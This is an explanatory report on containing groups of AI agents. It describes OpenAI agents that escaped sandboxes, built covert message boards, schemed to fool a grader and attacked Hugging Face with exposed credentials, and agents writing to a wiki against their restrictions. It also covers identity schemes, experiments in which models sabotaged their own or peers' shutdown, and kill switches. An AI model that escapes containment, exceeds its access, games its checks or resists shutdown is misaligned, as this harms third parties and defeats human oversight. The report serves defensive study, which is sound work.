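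The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the rebuild, the renewed internet access and the new message board to 8 July. The table's more detailed dates show that the repair lasted just under two days and that the cybersecurity tests were off for much of that time. The first outside connection came only about three hours after the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues studied began.

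The repair closed the route it targeted. Agents tried to regain administrator control on 9 July and failed, and they succeeded on 13 July only by finding another flaw. Their new way onto the internet also used a previously unknown flaw. The repair was not enough because the service had other routes and OpenAI had put thousands of persistent agents back to work beside it. This is close to the earlier example of an agent with 100 ways to do harm, except that many agents were searching at once.

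Erasing a channel does little good if the next group of agents can easily invent another. The agents did not need to remember the old message board to build a new one. The agent that started the main board knew of no other, although some agents had set up a separate one about five hours earlier. That agent had decided that its task was impossible, noticed traces of other agents in the package service, and realised that it could leave them a message. Within a few hours of that first message, more than 50 agents were using the main board.

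Replacing the service could erase the old messages, but it did not change the habits the model had already learned. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents had access to the first message board and the internet. In a later review of one training run, OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. Some agents had also earned rewards for getting round the limits of their environment, which made them more likely to try it again. OpenAI thinks this experience probably helped the agents think of using the package service as a message board.

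However, this was not a fair test of a repair aimed at communication, because the responders had not understood the message board's importance and erased it only as a side effect. If they had removed the package service altogether, as OpenAI did later in July, the agents would have lost both their communication channel and their way out. The failure is strong evidence against patching one route and leaving the rest of the environment unchanged, but much weaker evidence against isolation in general.

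### From one escape to a group attack

The agents could escape their sandboxes without working together. After the rebuild, the first outside connection came about 16 hours before the first write to the new board. On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One of them tried to reach the internet, ran into OpenAI's network controls and strategically found a way past them. Teamwork may have mattered more in May, when agents first reached the internet partly by using information from the original board.

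The board's main effect was to let every agent use what one agent had discovered, so a sandbox that stops nearly every agent can still fail to contain the group. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out. If they cannot communicate, only the agents that find one will escape, 1.2 on average. There is a 70% chance that at least one agent will find a way out, and if the agents can communicate, all 1,200 may then be able to follow it.

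On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent got confidential data out of a Hugging Face server. Another agent repeated the method and shared it, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join the attack. Less than 13 hours after first running code on a single machine, the agents had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

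Later agents could also use what earlier agents had discovered. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's security team investigated an alert that day and connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July.

The agents attacked because of a mistaken belief. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check their records to see whether they had used the intended flaw, so they spent days planning how to get around that check. OpenAI's version had no such check, and they could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

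Hugging Face seemed a promising place to learn about the grader. Wijk and colleagues found that, of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 were interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Finding solutions was probably not the main aim for many of the agents, though OpenAI's first statement had described them as looking for solutions.

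Some agents gave up their own chances in order to help the others. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments, including requests to find agents that were about to run out of budget and persuade them to try risky experiments. If an experiment crashed its sandbox, the agent inside could no longer act, but the others could still learn from the result. Developers will therefore underestimate a group of agents if they assume that a failed attempt has no effect after the agent that made it stops.

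### Refusals, poor teamwork and missing safeguards

Not every agent took part. OpenAI quotes agents that called the attack unethical and left the board, and reports that some took destructive action to stop transfers of private data. In another case, an agent asked the group whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first dropped the idea.

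These refusals had little effect on the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." No agent tried to alert a person, and a search of the records found only three to six that considered it. Training more agents to refuse would still help, because fewer would then look for flaws, but an agent that refused did not remove what others had already posted.

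The agents often worked together badly. They overwrote each other's files and ignored requests to pause, and one accidentally impersonated another. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to its risky plan and took their silence as permission. Several confidently predicted when their sandboxes would restart and were wrong. The agents never found a general way to fool the grader. Wijk and colleagues find it hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. Poor teamwork probably slowed the agents down, but it did not protect Hugging Face. Developers are also training agents to collaborate better.

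The strongest reason not to generalise from the incident is that OpenAI ran the agents without its production safeguards. In a later test, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI's automated reviewers for its products were also not running during the July tests. An ordinary customer's agent is therefore much less likely to behave this way than the agents in the incident.

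If a hundredfold reduction applied equally to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain. Those seven could still share a discovery, but they would make far fewer attempts and might never attract the others, so the reduction could do even more for a group than for a single agent. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and "could fall" does not mean that every model improved this much. The result also complicates Brooker's view that prompts cannot make agents safe, since instructions may make dangerous behaviour far rarer even if they cannot rule it out. However, this test changed both the instructions and the software around the model.

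### OpenAI's new isolation and how it has performed

After discovering the attack, OpenAI stopped the tests and removed the package service from its research sandboxes. It now requires the riskiest code to run in virtual machines, with network controls around each sandbox and a separate set around the larger group of machines. It has also restricted or replaced other shared services and is trying to prevent any program from changing its own network limits. High-risk agents may use only a controlled service that supplies stored web content and must have no route to the live internet.

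The July repair blocked particular flaws, but this design is meant to contain agents even when they find more. If an agent breaks out of its virtual machine, it should still meet another barrier. OpenAI plans to have its own models test the barriers continually, because an ordinary change to the system can open a new gap. Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

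Soon after the new measures were introduced, in September, a model in training exploited a configuration mistake to reach the live internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The isolation had failed again, but this time OpenAI found out during the training run.

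A more deliberate test followed in October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving training and evaluation into offline environments and using the company's strongest models to attack them. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, teams of agents tried to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate between isolated sandboxes. Some tests began with an agent already in full control of its host machine, to see whether the outer barriers would hold by themselves.

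The agents communicated in several ways without a network connection or shared files. In most of these tests, OpenAI had shown them the channel or told them how to use it, so the results do not show that agents would discover such channels unprompted. Most of the channels were also slow, which would make it hard to send a large dataset but not a password or a short instruction. Agents that share equipment are evidently difficult to isolate completely, even if none of them can reach the internet.

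These results partly fit both the containment view and the sceptical view. OpenAI found weaknesses by looking for them, as defenders of containment recommend, and could work on them before an agent used them in an attack. But its strongest agents still found gaps after a major redesign. Sandboxes may therefore carry over better when developers keep testing them and combine them with other barriers than when developers build them once and then trust them.

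### Agents on a public wiki

Agents also worked together in a case that did not involve the package service. Researchers found about 18,000 posts by agents under more than 3,700 names, mostly on a little-used German wiki, and published the posts on the website collusion.wiki. The agents were answering timed questions and could read the web, but their developer had meant to stop them from writing to it. They found a way to write anyway, and used the wiki to share answers and methods for getting round their restrictions. Many had received the same questions, so they could copy each other's answers.

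The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). They first posted successfully on the wiki on 24 May and began coordinating in large numbers on 16 June. The researchers think this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The researchers later found ten more websites that agents had used to communicate, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), though nobody has yet traced most of these to a company.

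The wiki case makes it less likely that the July incident happened only because one service was badly chosen. The agents in the wiki case were under a different restriction, which let them read but not write, and they again turned limited access into a shared channel. The evidence is weaker than for July, because the researchers call their findings preliminary and could see only the agents' posts, not their reasoning.

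### How far the evidence goes

The incident shows that agents can escape a sandbox, build a channel that nobody gave them, and use it for an attack their developers didn't intend. Like the February 2026 cases, though, it doesn't show how often this happens, and the conditions were unusual. OpenAI combined impossible tasks, very large budgets, disabled safeguards and a model trained for persistence, so the incident can't show how much each contributed.

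This case also does not show how capable agents must be before they become this hard to contain. OpenAI did not give a weaker model the same tasks, budgets and package service to see whether it would rebuild the channel too. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that even a long-running single agent probably could not have, but they could not measure the difference because there was no matching group of agents without a message board.

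The investigation had other limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. They left most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes missed for a while, and they often accepted an attacker's own view of what it was doing. The researchers could not rule out that the agents were deliberately misleading them. About 7% of the records also contained actions that the original agents had faked, although all the examples found were small tests.

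OpenAI set the period the researchers could investigate and could remove non-public information from their account. The researchers state that these removals did not affect their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They received free use of OpenAI's models but no payment. Their investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs. Their work therefore independently supports the account of how the agents behaved, but almost all the evidence that the new isolation is better comes from OpenAI.

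## Whether rate limits and identity schemes bind agents that can multiply

A sandbox is of little use to a website that wants agents to visit. The site's operators have to let in strangers' agents and keep order with rate limits and identity checks. The two depend on each other, because a per-agent limit does little if the site cannot tell how many agents one person controls.

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had this problem within days of becoming popular. In early 2026 it claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found that the site had left its main database open to anyone, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Nothing limited how many agents a person could register. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli, a researcher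 at Wiz, said he could register a million in minutes. Nagli also wrote on X that his own agent had registered about 500,000. If the 1.5 million included those accounts, the other owners averaged about 59 each.

Even the 17,000 figure may overcount people, since the site identified owners by email address and X account, and one person can have several of each. Moltbook also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, so people could post as agents. Wiz concluded that the network consisted largely of people running fleets of bots. None of this required a capable agent, because a few lines of code could register accounts in a loop.

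### Limits per agent and limits per owner

If a site allows each identity r actions an hour, someone with k identities can take k × r. With a limit of two posts an hour, the average owner on Moltbook, who has 88 agents, could make 176 posts an hour, and an owner with 500,000 agents could make a million. All 1.5 million agents could make 3 million posts an hour, compared with 34,000 if each owner had one agent.

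The site could instead charge for each identity or apply the limit to each owner. The table shows the effect of each change, using an invented fee of $1.

| Agents one owner has | Posts an hour at two per agent | Cost at $1 per agent | Posts an hour at two per owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $1 | 2 |
| 88 | 176 | $88 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 1,000,000 | $500,000 | 2 |

A fee for each identity makes it more expensive to multiply but doesn't limit how many identities an agent can have. Whether it deters anyone depends on how long an identity lasts and what each post is worth. An identity that posts twice an hour makes 336 posts a week, so a $1 fee adds only 0.3 cents to the cost of each one. A spammer who earns one cent a post would still make a profit. If the site banned each spamming identity after ten posts, the fee would come to ten cents a post and the spammer would lose money. A small fee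 may therefore be enough, but only if the site is good at detecting abuse.

Instead of charging money, a site can require a phone number or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. More capable agents may get past these obstacles more easily, and Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *IDs for AI Systems* that progress in AI may make CAPTCHAs ineffective.

A limit per owner holds however many agents the owner has, but it can be too strict for an owner who serves many customers. If the limit is one post every 30 minutes, a company with 88 agents serving 88 customers would get one post from each agent every 44 hours. The limit also works only if the site can count owners. Somebody who signs up as 50 different owners gets 50 times the limit, just as somebody with 50 agents would under a per-agent limit.

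### Why a site cannot count strangers by itself

In a Sybil attack, a single party poses as many. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large network cannot realistically prevent such attacks without a trusted authority to vouch that different identities belong to different parties.

The proof assumes conditions that favor the defenders. Every message reaches everyone within a fixed time, attackers cannot flood the network, and nobody has enough computing power to break its encryption. An honest participant presents one identity, while a dishonest one can present as many as its resources allow. An identity can be a code derived from a cryptographic key. Nobody else can forge it, and it stays the same across messages, so recipients can tell when two messages came from the same keyholder. But the keyholder can create a thousand more keys, and cryptography cannot show whether two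 keys belong to different people.

Without a trusted authority, a participant can test newcomers itself by giving each one a task that uses scarce resources, such as a puzzle to solve within a minute. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 1,000 times as much computing power can pass as 1,000 participants. The participant must also test all newcomers at once, because otherwise the attacker can solve puzzles one after another, each under a new name, without limit.

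The other option is to accept newcomers that existing members vouch for. If ten members' endorsements are enough, ten dishonest members can admit an unlimited number of fake identities, and a smaller group can do the same if it has enough computing power to pose as ten. Members must also test newcomers at the same time. If 1,000 honest members test them at different times, even the weakest attacker can show a different identity to each group of ten and end up with 100 identities that everyone accepts. A system that can tolerate a third of its identities being faulty could then tolerate only one dishonest participant in 300.

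A network could avoid these problems if all participants had nearly equal resources, everyone tested all newcomers at the same moment, and more participants had to vouch for a newcomer than there were dishonest participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large network. Equal resources seem especially unlikely among AI agents, since one owner may run an agent on a laptop while another rents a data centre.

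The proof does not apply to a trusted issuer because it covers only what strangers can learn from each other's messages. The issuer can use other evidence, such as a passport or a company register. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party gets only one identity, so in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person. That can be slow and expensive, and the issuer must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

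Some systems rely implicitly on an identity issuer. A network that counts members by internet address, for example, depends on the organisations that allocate addresses, and Douceur warns that a change they make to their rules for unrelated reasons could undermine the network's security. Likewise, a site that counts owners by their X accounts depends on X to stop people from opening several.

With AI agents, the issuer would have to count people or companies, because a limit of one identity per agent doesn't constrain an owner who can copy the agent at will. This holds however capable the agents are. A limit based on passport checks would bind the owner of a thousand brilliant agents as effectively as the owner of a thousand simple scripts, unless someone used a forged or borrowed passport.

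### How agent identity schemes work

Chan and colleagues propose an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly a single chat session or running copy. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane and leads to its maintenance and accident records. An agent's ID would contain a unique code and information such as past incidents, safety certificates and the company running it. That company would sign the ID digitally so that a website could detect a forgery.

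These IDs are not scarce, because the company would issue a new one each time a user opened a chat. They could still support a rate limit if each instance's ID were linked, as Chan and colleagues suggest, to the instances that created it and the instances it creates. A website could then apply one limit to an agent and all its sub-agents. But a user can break a link by copying the contents of an old session into a new one, and an agent run on a private computer has no company to issue it an ID. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that services slow down agents without IDs but not shut them out.

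A shop can use an ID to identify the agent that is calling, but not to check whether the agent's owner approved the purchase. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, add proof of permission. Their scheme builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another, or let an app read their calendar. It uses three tokens, small digital documents that a service can verify. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third, the delegation token, records what the user allows the agent to do and until when. The user signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two so that nobody can attach it to a different agent.

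The tokens can also describe an agent's limitations. In an example from South and colleagues, a doctor's text-only agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a patient's full records, including a video it cannot process, and the doctor overlooks the agent's caveat that it did not use all the information. If a token had listed this limitation, the portal could have requested human review of the video. This use of identity addresses incompetence and requires only an accurate description from the agent.

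South and colleagues think language models interpret permissions written in ordinary language too unreliably to enforce them, so they want conventional software to enforce fixed rules about which files, services and accounts an agent can reach. The reasoning is the same as for Brooker's gateway. Owners would probably prefer to state permissions in ordinary language, so a model could translate their wishes into these rules, and the owner would check the result.

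### One purchase, from owner to sub-agent

Suppose a woman wants her agent to buy a plane ticket. She signs in to an identity provider, registers the agent and signs a delegation token that allows one purchase of up to $600 from a particular airline before Friday. The agent finds a ticket for $450 and starts a sub-agent to pay for it. In a well-designed system, the sub-agent gets a narrower token that allows a purchase of up to $450 from that airline in the next ten minutes. If the agent passed on its own token, the sub-agent could spend the full $600.

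The airline checks that the signatures are genuine, that nothing has expired and that no step grants more permissions than the one before. Its records then link the sub-agent to the agent and the agent to the owner. Parts of this chain are still under development. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes Transaction Tokens, a specification meant to carry permissions along such a chain and narrow them at each step. NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* calls delegation over several steps the unresolved hard problem.

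Narrowing each token does not limit what sub-agents can spend together. If the agent starts three sub-agents and each gets a valid token for $450, each payment is below the $600 limit but the total is $1,350. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes keeping one record of the total limit, which works like the per-owner limit but for spending. The system reserves money in that record before each payment, and only then issues a single-use credential. After the first sub-agent had reserved $450, only $150 would remain, so the other two requests would fail.

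If the owner revokes the delegation, the identity provider marks it as invalid, and an airline that checks with the provider before each sale will refuse the next request. An airline that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting the token until it expires. The sub-agent's token may also keep working, unless the provider cancels every token derived from the first or the airline checks the whole chain. With ten-minute tokens and a limit of two actions a minute per agent, one agent could take up to 20 more actions after the revocation, and 30 agents could take up to 600.

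Revoking an agent's credential does not undo a completed purchase or retrieve copied data. It also does not stop the agent, which may have other means of access. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants identified credential revocation as needing more attention.

### Borrowed, shared and found credentials

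These checks are much weaker if an agent can use somebody else's credentials. Many services accept an API key, which is a password for programs, or a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. NIST points out that neither proves who is calling. Moltbook's database contained the keys of all 1.5 million agents, so an outsider could have posted as any of them without registering an account. The database also exposed private messages in which some agents had sent each other OpenAI keys. Moltbook closed the holes about three hours after Wiz first contacted it, but its first repair still let outsiders edit posts.

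A capable agent may search for credentials as part of solving a problem. NIST warns that even an agent with narrow permissions may find orphaned credentials, which are valid logins that nobody manages any more. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents similarly found credentials that users had left exposed. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies advised organisations that train or test agents to expect the agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

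Short lifetimes are a good defence against found credentials, because a login that expires after an hour won't work for an agent that finds it a year later. They do less against an agent that can get a replacement, as Microsoft's did when its token expired. Another defence ties a token to a secret key that the caller must prove it holds, so a copied token is useless by itself. But an agent that controls the computer where the key is stored can still use both, and an agent without the key may persuade the rightful holder to make the request.

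Security engineers call the last case a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Every credential is valid and its proper owner presents it, so checking identity more carefully doesn't help. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST recommends combining several measures against it, including minimal permissions and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

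Agents can also obtain credentials by asking their users for them. Some tool protocols let an agent request more information in the middle of a task, and NIST notes that an agent could use this feature to ask for a password and then act as the user. The websites it visited would receive the user's own login, so their operators would have no reason to check for an agent.

Borrowing an ID is harder to prevent than stealing one because the owner cooperates. Chan and colleagues compare it to an adult buying alcohol for a minor, where even a perfect ID check can't control who gets the drink. They expect people to hesitate before lending an ID, since the borrower could ruin its reputation. That risk may restrain two companies that deal with each other regularly, but it seems much less likely to restrain two copies of an agent that pursue the same goal and don't care which of them gets banned.

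Single-use credentials for one specific action are probably the hardest for a capable agent to misuse. A used credential no longer works, and an agent that borrows an unused one can take only the action its owner already approved. Such credentials are easier to design for payments than for open-ended work. In the February 2026 NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues ask the public how to give an agent the fewest permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do.

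### Tracing and liability

Identity schemes can still help after an agent has done harm. Chan and colleagues imagine someone who has an agent create many sub-agents, perhaps through several AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone service records each sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, investigators follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that investigators could often trace the calls through internet addresses instead, so on a conservative view the IDs would mainly save time.

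IDs also let separate services recognise the same agent. If a malfunctioning agent starts spamming discussion forums, each forum can block it, but it can move on to the next. If the forums see the same ID, they can all report the agent to the company running it. This works only if services require IDs, because an agent evading restrictions has good reason not to offer one. The agents on the German wiki did name their developer, but services cannot count on other agents doing so.

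A victim who can identify an agent's owner also has somebody to sue, although the law has not settled when an owner is responsible. But a stolen ID leads to the wrong person. While Moltbook's keys were exposed, a post under an agent's name was poor evidence that the agent or its owner had written it. Chan and colleagues warn that relying on weak IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise to defend themselves, and they advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive.

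Tracing and per-owner limits both work better if IDs lead to real people, but such IDs reduce users' privacy. Thieves could steal the database that links agents to users, or a government could force a company to reveal who is behind a particular agent. In their later work on infrastructure, Chan and colleagues still list as unresolved the question of when an ID should identify the user.

### Standards and adoption

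NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The work on identity began earlier that month with a concept paper that considers how to apply existing standards such as OAuth to agents. The proposed project covers agents inside companies, where managers can control both the agents and the systems those agents use. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later, so it will not at first address a site like Moltbook.

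*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a post NIST published on 27 October, sets out ten principles for agent identity that more than 600 responses to an earlier paper helped shape. Biometric Update reports that the principles give each agent its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet meet all ten principles.

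The next step is to build working examples and publish a practical guide. The notice for Galluzzo's 10 November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), still describes the demonstration project as planned. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the US government itself had no unified way to establish the identity of AI agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

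Surveys suggest that most companies have not taken the basic step of giving each agent its own identity. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, produced one with Aembit, which sells access management for software and AI agents. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 36% of the organisations give an agent its own identity, 43% use shared or generic accounts, and 52% use an application's identity. The figures total more than 100%, so some organisations evidently use several methods. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, 68% cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's.

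Strata, another company that sells identity software, reports similar weaknesses from its own survey. Of the organisations that responded, 44% used unchanging API keys for agents and 35% used shared accounts. Only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a responsible person across all their systems, and 21% kept a real-time list of active agents. *69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* (2026) reports that 32% of companies give each agent its own restricted identity, but it names no sponsor, so it adds little support.

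Aembit and Strata benefit if customers believe that agent identity is poorly managed, and the survey answers depend on what respondents know about their own systems. But the surveys agree with NIST's observation that people commonly share their own logins with agents. Companies where this happens have many agents behind one identity, whereas Moltbook had many identities behind one person. A rate limit on a shared account caps the whole group, but one runaway agent can use up the allowance for all the others. The company also cannot tell from the account which agent was responsible, and revoking the credential cuts off every agent that uses it.

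## Whether a group of capable agents can be stopped in time

Revoking credentials leaves the agents running, so somebody may also have to stop them. A kill switch works on a group only if the agents don't interfere with the switch, the stop reaches every copy and sub-agent, and it comes before the harm is done. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. For example, an agent may accept a shutdown after starting five others that nobody knows about, and stopping all six does little good if they published a stolen database an hour earlier.

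### Why an agent might leave its switch alone

Even an agent with no survival instinct may resist being turned off. An agent whose goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off first, so disabling the switch helps it succeed. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a rational agent would prefer to keep the switch working.

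In the game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot wants whatever the human wants, but it isn't sure whether the action would make the human better off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability p and −10 otherwise. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. If it waits, the human usually judges the action correctly but errs with probability e. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e, and a bad one with probability e. The expected value of waiting is therefore 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e, or 10p − 10e.

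Waiting is better than acting when 10p − 10e is greater than 20p − 10, which simplifies to e < 1 − p. The human's chance of misjudging the action must therefore be smaller than the chance that the action is bad. The table shows what happens as the robot grows more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the human errs 10% of the time | Human error rate below which the robot waits |
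|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

A more confident robot therefore defers less. Below 50% confidence, it prefers switching itself off to acting, and it waits for the human only if the human's error rate e is below its confidence p. If the human never errs, waiting is at least as good as acting however confident the robot is, because the human's decision tells the robot whether the action was good. If the human presses the switch at random, so that e is one half, the decision carries no such information and waiting is worth exactly half as much as acting.

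Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of human error, in which people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, but the trade-off is the same. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

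The game is somewhat discouraging about capable agents. They will probably be surer of their plans, often with good reason, and people will find those plans harder to judge, so p and e may rise together. People can also make mistakes, as Flux's owner did in February 2026 by taking it down because of a misreading. A group could make this worse. An agent that is 80% sure of a plan might become 95% sure after several others agree with it, and stop deferring, even if they all run the same model and share its blind spots. The game doesn't cover this group effect because it has only one robot and one human.

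The model also assumes that the agent wants what the human wants. An agent with its own goal would learn from the human's objection only that the human was in its way. The game describes how a helpful agent could come to override people, and suggests that designers should keep agents uncertain about what people want. Experiments are needed to find out whether today's agents resist shutdown.

### Experiments on resisting shutdown

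In May 2025, Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave several models a series of maths problems and told them to allow a shutdown that would come before they finished. Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row* reports that, in up to 100 runs each, OpenAI's Codex Mini sabotaged the shutdown 12 times, o3 7 times and o4-mini once. Most models from other companies complied. When Palisade left out the instruction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet interfered in 3 of 100 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9, according to Antena 3's *Cercetatorii susțin ca Chatgpt o3 a ocolit oprirea sa într-un test controlat*.

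Seven cases in 100 runs are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 14%, so these small counts are weak evidence about which model is worse. Palisade also tested the models through OpenAI's developer interface, which lacks some of the safeguards in ChatGPT.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made a more serious criticism in 2025, arguing that the behaviour looked more like confusion about priorities than self-preservation. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models plainly that the shutdown took precedence, the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tested more models and wordings. Its paper *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reported sabotage in up to 97% of runs in some conditions, and found that some models, including Grok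 4 and GPT-5, still interfered at times despite explicit instructions not to.

Clearer instructions evidently help a lot, but they help some models more than others. The reason a model blocks a shutdown also matters less to the person trying to shut the model down than to the person designing it, because the shutdown fails even if the model blocked it only to finish its maths.

Models may also protect each other. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter, Crispino and colleagues staged scenarios in which one model could affect the shutdown of another. Some models interfered with the shutdown without being asked, and did so more readily for a model that had cooperated with them before. The scenarios were artificial, and the models may have been role-playing. But a developer that uses one AI system to supervise and stop others would have to worry about this behaviour whatever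 its cause.

Even a low rate of resistance is a problem if the stop depends on each agent's cooperation. If each of 100 agents independently had a 7% chance of resisting, about seven would be expected to carry on, and the chance that all of them would stop would be less than one in a thousand. A switch that the agents cannot affect is therefore better.

### Cutting off the model's output

OpenAI announced such a switch for its research systems on 9 November 2026. *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job using a model and can stop the model's output. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains that each job receives an ID when it starts. Whenever the job asks for output, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the ID is still authorised. Once a person or a monitoring system ends the job, Control Room refuses all its further requests.

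OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because research code is spread across many teams and changes constantly. The check therefore doesn't depend on the agent's own program obeying a command. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. This changes the robot's options in the Off-Switch Game, because disabling the switch now has the same effect as pressing it. To keep running, an agent would have to obtain a false authorisation or find another model to run on.

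The stop reaches every agent working under the same ID, even if the job uses several models. It would not affect a sub-agent that runs under a different ID or on another company's model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job may also keep running after it loses access to the model, as Ash's two background programs would have.

Once Control Room receives the order, the stop takes at most 35 seconds. The delay exists because the system briefly stores recent authorisations to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Control Room covers research, where OpenAI considers the need greatest. The company already had ways to take down the models that serve its customers.

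### The time before the order

Thirty-five seconds is short compared with the time people take to decide. The Next Web (2026) reports that, under a rule OpenAI adopted after the attack on Hugging Face, automated alerts page researchers and security engineers, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule's best feature is that a team still arguing after half an hour has to stop the agent, whereas in most organisations an unresolved argument would leave it running.

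The rule has not always worked as intended. In September, an OpenAI research model got out of its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued until somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". People had apparently been relying on the automatic stop.

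A group of agents can take many more actions during the longer of these delays. Suppose 700 agents, as many as joined the July attack, each take one action every ten seconds. They would take about 2,450 actions in 35 seconds, 126,000 in half an hour and 630,000 in two and a half hours. Most of those actions might be harmless, and any of the three delays would be short enough to stop an attack that needs days of exploration, but an agent can copy a password in a single action.

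A response within half an hour would probably have been fast enough in July. OpenAI estimated afterwards that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Axios. That estimate depends on detection, which is a separate problem. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that some agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

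For severe cases, OpenAI wants software to order the stop without a human decision. Even a fast automatic stop depends on the accuracy of the alerts that trigger it, and each false alarm interrupts somebody's work. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room, how many stops followed false alerts, or any independent test of the 35-second figure. Without the false alarm rate, it is hard to judge whether staff will leave an automatic stop switched on.

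### Copies out of reach

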